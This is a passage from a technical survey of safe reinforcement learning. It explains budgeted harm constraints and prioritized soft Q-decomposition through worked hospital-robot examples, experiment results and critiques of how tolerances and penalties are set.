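All three designs assume that the actions the robot may take depend only on where it is and on the rule. This is true of strict priorities, but under a limit on accumulated harm, the agent must also track how much of its allowance is left.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, add this remaining budget to the state. Their agent first learns the least future harm that can follow each action, ignoring the task. An action is available only if this minimum is within the budget δ. If outcomes are certain and the action causes harm c, the next budget is

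δ′ = (δ − c) / γ

Dividing the allowance by γ accounts for discounting. Harm one step later counts only γ times as much, so the same allowance covers more of it.

The robot that drives round an endless series of corners does 0.04 harm and makes one more delivery each time it goes fast. Suppose the harm is certain, the limit on discounted harm is 0.05, and γ is 0.9. The robot can go fast at the first corner, and its budget at the next is then 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. It has to take 13 corners slowly before the budget is back above 0.04 and it can go fast again. After that second fast corner, its total discounted harm is about 0.049, still within the limit. Without a record of the budget, thresholded Q-learning went fast at every corner and accumulated a discounted harm of 0.4.

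This update fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that on one day in ten the robot's only way through causes 0.2 harm, and on other days it can avoid harm completely. Ignoring discounting, the minimum expected harm is 0.02, which is within a limit of 0.05. But on a bad day the robot would still have a budget of 0.05 and no action that stays within it. Brahmanage and Kumar's solution is to give each state its own unavoidable harm plus whatever the agent had to spare:

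δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s,a)) / γ

Here V(s′) is the least expected harm from the next state, and Q(s,a) is the least expected harm after the chosen action. In the example, the robot has 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 to spare, so its budget is 0.23 on a bad day and 0.03 on any other. The average is 0.1 · 0.23 + 0.9 · 0.03 = 0.05, which equals the limit. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that if the values are exact and the limit is at least the minimum expected harm, an agent that follows this rule always has an available action and stays within the limit on average.

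However, the rule can forbid useful actions that the limit would permit. In the earlier example of a lift that breaks down on one day in ten, waiting is harmless, so the robot's budget stays at 0.05 and it can never take the crowded route, which has a harm of 0.2. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that the restriction may be stricter than necessary when outcomes are uncertain.

Their method also contains strict priority as a special case, although they don't present it that way. Suppose the initial budget equals the least possible harm. The agent can then take only the safest actions, and the updated budget again equals the least possible harm from the next state. The task values it learns at this budget are exactly the restricted values from the two-turn example, where left is worth 0 if the budget is 0, but 100 if the budget is 0.1.

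Training uses only recorded data. The agent first learns the minimum-harm values. It then gives each recorded step a random budget large enough to make the recorded action available, and calculates the budget for the next step. Finally, it learns task values and a policy from these extended records with an ordinary method for learning from fixed data. Every recorded step remains usable, and one trained policy can handle any budget. Nothing explicitly blocks the policy from choosing unavailable actions, but it stays near the recorded behaviour, and Brahmanage and Kumar found that no extra penalty was necessary.

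Brahmanage and Kumar compared their agent with four others that adapt to different cost limits, on 38 simulated tasks with three limits and three training runs each. Their agent's average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks, compared with 34 for the next best method, CAPS. They report that it outperformed all four on 16 tasks. These are averages, so they don't show that every run was safe. On one task where a simulated robot had to press buttons, the average cost was 0.79 of the limit, with a spread of ±2.10.

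Another experiment used a simulated ship trained on about two years of traffic records from the Singapore Strait. It earned a reward for reaching its destination and incurred a cost whenever it came within 555 metres of another vessel. The tests used the most congested fifth of the scenarios.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Close-encounter rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 100% | 30% |
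| Brahmanage and Kumar's agent | 88% | 26% |
| CAPS | 73% | 23% |
| LSPC | 23% | 17% |
| CCAC | 0% | 11% |

The agent reached its goal more often than the other learned controllers, but it also had more close encounters than any of them. The other ships replayed their recorded paths and didn't react to the agent, so the result is little evidence of how real captains would respond.

Enforcing several limits at once is harder than the paper suggests. Brahmanage and Kumar learn the minimum cost for each limit separately and keep the actions that satisfy each limit considered alone. Suppose a left turn takes the robot to a place where it can avoid collisions by waiting, or avoid delay by driving through a crowd. The turn satisfies each limit considered alone, because the robot can bring either cost to zero. But if waiting breaks the delay limit and driving breaks the collision limit, no action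 after the turn satisfies both. The method makes the same mistake as combining Idle's safety with Greedy's deliveries, because the two minimum costs belong to different policies.

Brahmanage and Kumar's method lets the user change the budget after training but not the reward, which the user of a pretrained agent also needs to choose. A forward-backward pair that included the remaining budget in its state could allow both choices under a fixed safety rule, with one more input than the ordinary pair. Letting the user choose the safety rule too would require the larger network with a safety vector. As of October 2026, no published agent seems to pretrain restricted values for tasks and safety rules that its user chooses later. If more training is acceptable once the task is known, an agent can instead adapt value functions it already has, as prioritized soft Q-decomposition does.

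## Prioritized soft Q-decomposition: reusing trained value functions under a priority order

Suppose the hospital already has two value functions for its robot, one for avoiding people and one for delivering parcels, each trained without regard to the other task. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine such value functions under a priority order without training from scratch. Its method, PSQD, handles continuous actions such as joint angles, which thresholded Q-learning can't handle because it compares every action in turn.

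The idea comes from controlling robot arms. An arm with more joints than a task requires can keep its hand still while its elbow moves, and engineers use this spare freedom for less important tasks. *Towards Task-Prioritized Policy Composition* (Rietz, 2022) proposes an equivalent for learned policies, in which less important tasks may choose freely among actions that are about equally good for the more important one.

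### From a tolerance to a combined value

Soft Q-learning adds entropy to the reward, as soft forward-backward agents do, and picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value. Rietz and colleagues chose it because it finds many nearly optimal actions instead of one, which leaves more actions available for the lower-priority subtasks.

Every subtask i except the last has a tolerance εᵢ. An action a is acceptable to that subtask in state s if

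max Qᵢ(s,a′) − Qᵢ(s,a) ≤ εᵢ

where the maximum covers all actions a′. The agent may take only actions that are acceptable to every higher-priority subtask. Let c be 1 for those actions and 0 for all others. The combined value is then

Q(s,a) = ln c(s,a) + Q_last(s,a)

Since ln 1 is 0, an acceptable action keeps its value for the last subtask. Rietz and colleagues set ln 0 to minus infinity, so an unacceptable action has probability e^(−∞) = 0, however useful it is for the last subtask.

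Take the junction where the robot chose between the lobby and two corridors, and set the safety tolerance to 0.03.

| Action | Safety value | Shortfall from the safest | Delivery value | Combined value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | −0.08 | 0.07 | 10 | −∞ | 0% |
| Side corridor | −0.03 | 0.02 | 6 | 6 | 73% |
| Back corridor | −0.01 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 27% |

The robot would always take the back corridor with a tolerance of 0, but would cross the lobby 98% of the time with a tolerance of 0.1.

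When actions are continuous, the robot can't fill in such a table. Random guessing is also inefficient. If half the range of each of nine joints were acceptable, independently of the others, only one random action in 512 would be acceptable. But soft Q-learning also trains a network for each subtask that proposes actions roughly in proportion to e^Q, so the safety network proposes mostly safe actions. PSQD draws proposals from these networks, discards any that exceed a tolerance, and chooses among the rest in proportion to e^Q for the last subtask, after correcting for how often the networks propose each action.

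### Combining first, relearning second

In the zero-shot stage, PSQD puts the old value functions into the formula unchanged. The robot can act immediately, but its delivery values still include deliveries that the safety filter will later block, as in the two-turn example.

The adaptation stage corrects this by relearning the delivery values for a robot that takes only acceptable actions:

Q₂(s,a) = r₂ + γ · E[ln Σ e^Q₂(s′,a′)]

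The sum covers only the acceptable actions a′ in the next state s′, and becomes an integral when actions are continuous. The logarithm of the sum acts as a soft maximum, which is close to the largest value when one action is clearly best, so Q₂ is a soft version of the restricted value function.

In the two-turn example without discounting, if the tolerance is below 0.1, waiting is the only action allowed in the ward, so a left turn is worth ln e⁰ = 0. In the storeroom, the robot may deliver or wait, so a right turn is worth ln(e¹⁰ + e⁰), or just over 10. The robot now turns left about 0.005% of the time.

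Rietz and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the best soft policy within the acceptable actions. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and exact updates, so it doesn't cover the neural networks they use for continuous actions.

With more than two subtasks, the order of relearning matters. Rietz and colleagues give an example in which the first subtask rewards moving left, the second rewards moving right and the third rewards moving up. The original value functions for the first two may have no acceptable action in common, leaving no actions available for the third. PSQD therefore adapts the second subtask first. Its best action is then selected from those acceptable under the first subtask, so at least one action is acceptable under both. PSQD then adapts the third subtask to the remaining actions. The zero-shot stage uses unadapted value functions, so it can fail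 completely when higher-priority subtasks conflict.

### Reusing the old training data

The adaptation stage can reuse the records from the original delivery training. Each record holds a state, an action, the delivery reward and the next state. PSQD deletes the records whose actions are unacceptable and trains on the rest.

The robot can learn from these records without going back into the building to collect more data, even though the old robot ignored safety when it made them. A record of driving down an empty corridor shows where the robot ended up and what reward it received, and both would be the same for a careful robot. The update then computes the value of the next state from the acceptable actions there, not the old robot's next action.

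This works only if the remaining records cover what a careful robot needs to do. If the old robot always drove straight through a crowd, PSQD would delete those records and might have none left that show a detour. *Lever* (2026), which combines stored value functions by weighted sums, is similarly "strictly limited by transition coverage" when it works only from stored data.

### Getting out of a trap

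The first experiments used a point that moves around a square map, 20 units on each side, with an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U in its way. The top priority is to avoid the obstacle, with a penalty of at least 10 for each step inside it and a small penalty close by. The second priority is to reach the top of the map, with a penalty of 5 for each step outside that area.

The zero-shot agent never hit the obstacle. But when it started in the middle of the map, it sometimes made the two-turn mistake, moving straight up into the hollow of the U and staying there. Its original value function gave the hollow a high value because the goal was just beyond it, as if the agent could pass through the wall.

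After the agent adapted using only the old records, its values inside the hollow fell, and it drove out and around. On average, both this agent and one that adapted with new interaction did about as well as a path planner that Rietz and colleagues used as a near-ideal reference. This is good evidence for reusing data on a small map, where the original agent had started from random positions and probably visited most places, but a large hospital would be harder to cover.

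Rietz and colleagues then added a third subtask, reaching the right side of the map. When reaching the top had priority over reaching the right side, the adapted agent went up first and then right. When they swapped the two priorities, it went right first and then up. Avoiding the obstacle remained the highest priority in both cases.

They also compared PSQD with five alternatives on the original two subtasks:

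| Alternative | How it combines the subtasks |
|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) | Weighs the second subtask against staying close to the obstacle-avoidance policy |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | The same, with a different learning algorithm |
| Soft Q-decomposition | Adds value functions that both describe the agent's actual policy |
| Soft Q-learning composition | Adds value functions that each assume the agent pursues one subtask alone |
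| PSQD with a penalty | Subtracts 100 from the second reward for each unacceptable action |

Only PSQD avoided every collision while learning the second subtask. Some of the other methods got more reward on that subtask by driving through the obstacle, and none converged to a policy that satisfied the priority order.

The version with a penalty is the most informative comparison because it uses the same learned safety values and the same tolerance as PSQD. It may have failed partly because the penalty was too small. At a penalty of 5 per step, ignoring discounting, a shortcut that saves more than 20 steps makes up for one unacceptable action.

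The other comparisons are weaker evidence. Rietz and colleagues adapted the SAC and PPO alternatives themselves because they considered PSQD the first method for general problems of this kind with continuous actions. But Skalse and colleagues had already published policy-gradient methods for strict priorities, and Qiu and colleagues later ran one on a similar map with continuous movement. Comparing PSQD directly with one of those methods would have been more useful.

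### A robot arm with nine controls

The largest experiment used a simulated Franka Emika Panda robot arm, controlled by nine numbers at each step. The first priority was to keep every joint out of a red block, with a penalty of 10 whenever any part of the arm was inside. The second was to reach a green sphere, with a penalty proportional to the hand's distance from it and a bonus of 100 for arriving.

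The zero-shot arm stayed out of the block, and adaptation made it considerably better at reaching the sphere. An arm that used the sum of the two value functions moved through the block. Rietz and colleagues point out that the method behind this baseline wasn't designed for strict priorities. According to the notes accompanying the code, frietz58's *PSQD*, the arm collided because the reward scales or coefficients were poorly chosen. So the experiment shows that PSQD works with nine controls, but it doesn't show that a larger safety weight would have failed.

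### A single reward without a fixed weight

Rietz and colleagues say they are the first to show that such prioritised problems can be "scalarized", meaning turned into a problem with one reward. For two subtasks, the reward is

r(s,a) = ln c(s,a) + r₂(s,a)

This is consistent with the proof that no single reward can reproduce a strict priority, because that proof is about ranking all policies. The new reward doesn't reproduce the full ranking. It assigns minus infinity both to a policy that takes one slightly unacceptable action and to one that hits somebody every day, although strict priority ranks the first above the second. Among policies that stay within the tolerance, differences in harm don't affect the reward. Maximizing this reward can still produce a good policy, because finding one doesn't require the full ranking.

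The combined reward also isn't a fixed set of weights on harm and deliveries, because whether an action gets 0 or minus infinity depends on the state, the learned safety values and the tolerance. Someone has to solve the safety problem to find out which actions are acceptable before anyone can write down the combined reward. A user who can only set weights can't specify this reward.

A finite penalty can replace the infinite one when the values at a single decision are bounded. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how to give permission priority over an agent's own values, derives how large the penalty must be. For example, if every delivery value at a junction is between 0 and 10, subtracting 11 from the value of each unacceptable action puts it below every acceptable one. Unlike the safety weight M, this penalty doesn't grow as differences in harm get smaller,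 because the tolerance has already determined which differences matter.

Ranking an unacceptable action last is enough for an agent that always takes the best action, but not for a soft agent. Suppose a penalty lowers an unacceptable action's value from 10 to −1, and the only acceptable action has a value of 0. The soft agent would still take the unacceptable action 27% of the time. Setting that action's value to minus infinity makes the probability zero.

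### Setting the tolerance

Rietz and colleagues trained agents on the map with eight different tolerances, and averaged the results over five runs each.

| Tolerance | Avoiding the obstacle | Reaching the top |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1 or 0.25 | Near-optimal | No improvement |
| 0.63 or 1.58 | Near-optimal | Considerable improvement |
| 3.98, 10 or 100 | Moved through the obstacle | Optimal |

A tolerance of zero, which is closest to a literal strict priority, made the agent useless at its second subtask because, with continuous actions, one direction is nearly always very slightly better for avoiding the obstacle than all the others. The largest tolerance that worked was only 2.5 times the smallest that worked. The workable range may be wider, since the experiments included no values between 0.25 and 0.63 or between 1.58 and 3.98, but a user still has to find it.

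The paper recommends inspecting the learned safety values in important states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions. This is practical when the designer can identify those states, such as positions next to a known wall. It is harder in a hospital, where people may stand in a dangerous arrangement that nobody thought to check.

Rietz and colleagues also say that prioritised tasks are insensitive to the scale of each reward, which is true of the priority order but not of the algorithm. If the penalty for collisions doubles, the safety differences roughly double, so the tolerance has to double to allow about the same actions.

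Entropy adds a second problem of scale. Suppose one harmless move leads to a hall with ten equally harmless next moves, and another leads to a corridor with two. Counting only the next step, the hall has a soft safety value that is higher by

0.9 · (ln 10 − ln 2) ≈ 1.45

With a collision penalty of 1, this difference is larger than the penalty for a guaranteed collision. The filter could then reject the harmless corridor while accepting a route to the hall that hits someone. The safety reward must therefore be large relative to entropy, even though it is never added to the delivery reward. Rietz and colleagues note that other algorithms could train the original value functions. An algorithm without entropy would avoid this problem, though its policy might propose fewer alternatives.

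The agent can use the full tolerance ε at every step, so the total shortfall can reach ε/(1 − γ), as with the slack in Skalse and colleagues' method. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 10, which equals the penalty for one step inside the obstacle. The agent avoided the obstacle in the experiments, but the tolerance alone doesn't guarantee this.

Qiu and colleagues argue that PSQD can fail when the subtasks' values differ in scale, and that it relies on a computationally intensive grid search for continuous actions. The first criticism is only partly right, because PSQD never adds safety values to delivery values, but each tolerance does have to suit the scale of its own subtask. The published method draws samples from trained networks instead of searching a grid, though drawing enough good samples gets harder as the number of controls grows.

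Like Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm, LPPG-RL changes the direction of any policy step that would worsen a higher-priority objective, rather than filtering actions. By default, it allows no worsening. It also spends some updates on only the top one or few objectives, chosen at random, so that the policy doesn't get stuck before it has learned them.

In results averaged over ten runs on a map with one goal behind a rectangular obstacle, LPPG-RL completed all three subtasks: staying on the map, avoiding the obstacle and reaching the goal. Tercan and Prabhu's algorithm and one of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms reached the goal but failed to avoid the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues did not test PSQD. LPPG-RL needs no tolerance, but it trains a single policy for a fixed priority order, so it lacks PSQD's main benefit, the reuse of value functions that the agent already has.

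### Errors in the top-priority values

PSQD treats the learned safety values as correct and leaves them unchanged while the robot learns its lower-priority subtasks, so any errors in the safety values remain after adaptation. If no safety value is wrong by more than e, a filter with tolerance ε may accept an action whose true shortfall is as large as ε + 2e. One e comes from underestimating the safest action, and the other from overestimating the accepted action. With ε = 0.03 and e = 0.02, the filter could accept the lobby in the earlier example, because its true shortfall is 0.07.

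When actions are continuous, the robot finds the safest one by sampling, which adds another source of error. If the sample misses that action, the filter compares other actions with a worse one and becomes more permissive. Delivery training can also take the robot to places it rarely visited during safety training, where its safety values are least reliable.

A designer could train several safety networks and use their disagreement to detect unreliable estimates. Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) warn in *COP-Q* that handling uncertainty separately for safety and reward can make the estimates too pessimistic, because it ignores how the errors are related. Their method accounts for that relationship, but it addresses safe robot control in general, so whether it would improve PSQD is an open question.

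PSQD makes learning the second subtask safer than Skalse and colleagues' methods do, because its agent explores only actions that the filter accepts. Their methods don't guarantee safety during training. But PSQD's agent first has to learn the safety values, and in these experiments it learned them by running into the obstacle, so a hospital would want to do that step in simulation.

### New tasks after training

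PSQD needs a trained value function for each subtask before it can combine them. In Rietz and colleagues' 2024 ICLR slides, the environment is fixed, the designer sets the priority order, and the agent already has the top-priority value function. As with thresholded Q-learning, a new task, safety rule or tolerance makes the delivery values outdated, and a new safety rule also requires new safety values.

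A forward-backward agent could supply both value functions for the zero-shot stage as soon as the user defines the two rewards. It could then adapt using its pretraining data if the user can compute the delivery reward for every recorded step. This combination follows from how the two methods work, but nobody appears to have tested it. It would need no new interaction with the building, but would still need training for each new pair of rules and tasks and would inherit the forward-backward agent's errors in predicting harm.

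*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that learns its value functions separately, then minimises expected norm violations first and considers reward last, much like PSQD's zero-shot stage. *LexiSafe* (2026) cites PSQD and puts safety before reward when learning from recorded data. Rietz, Dos Martires and Stork (2026) returned to combining policies in *APC-RL*, but their agent learns how far to rely on policies trained from demonstrations. It can depart from those policies when they limit its performance, which a safety rule with strict priority should not allow.
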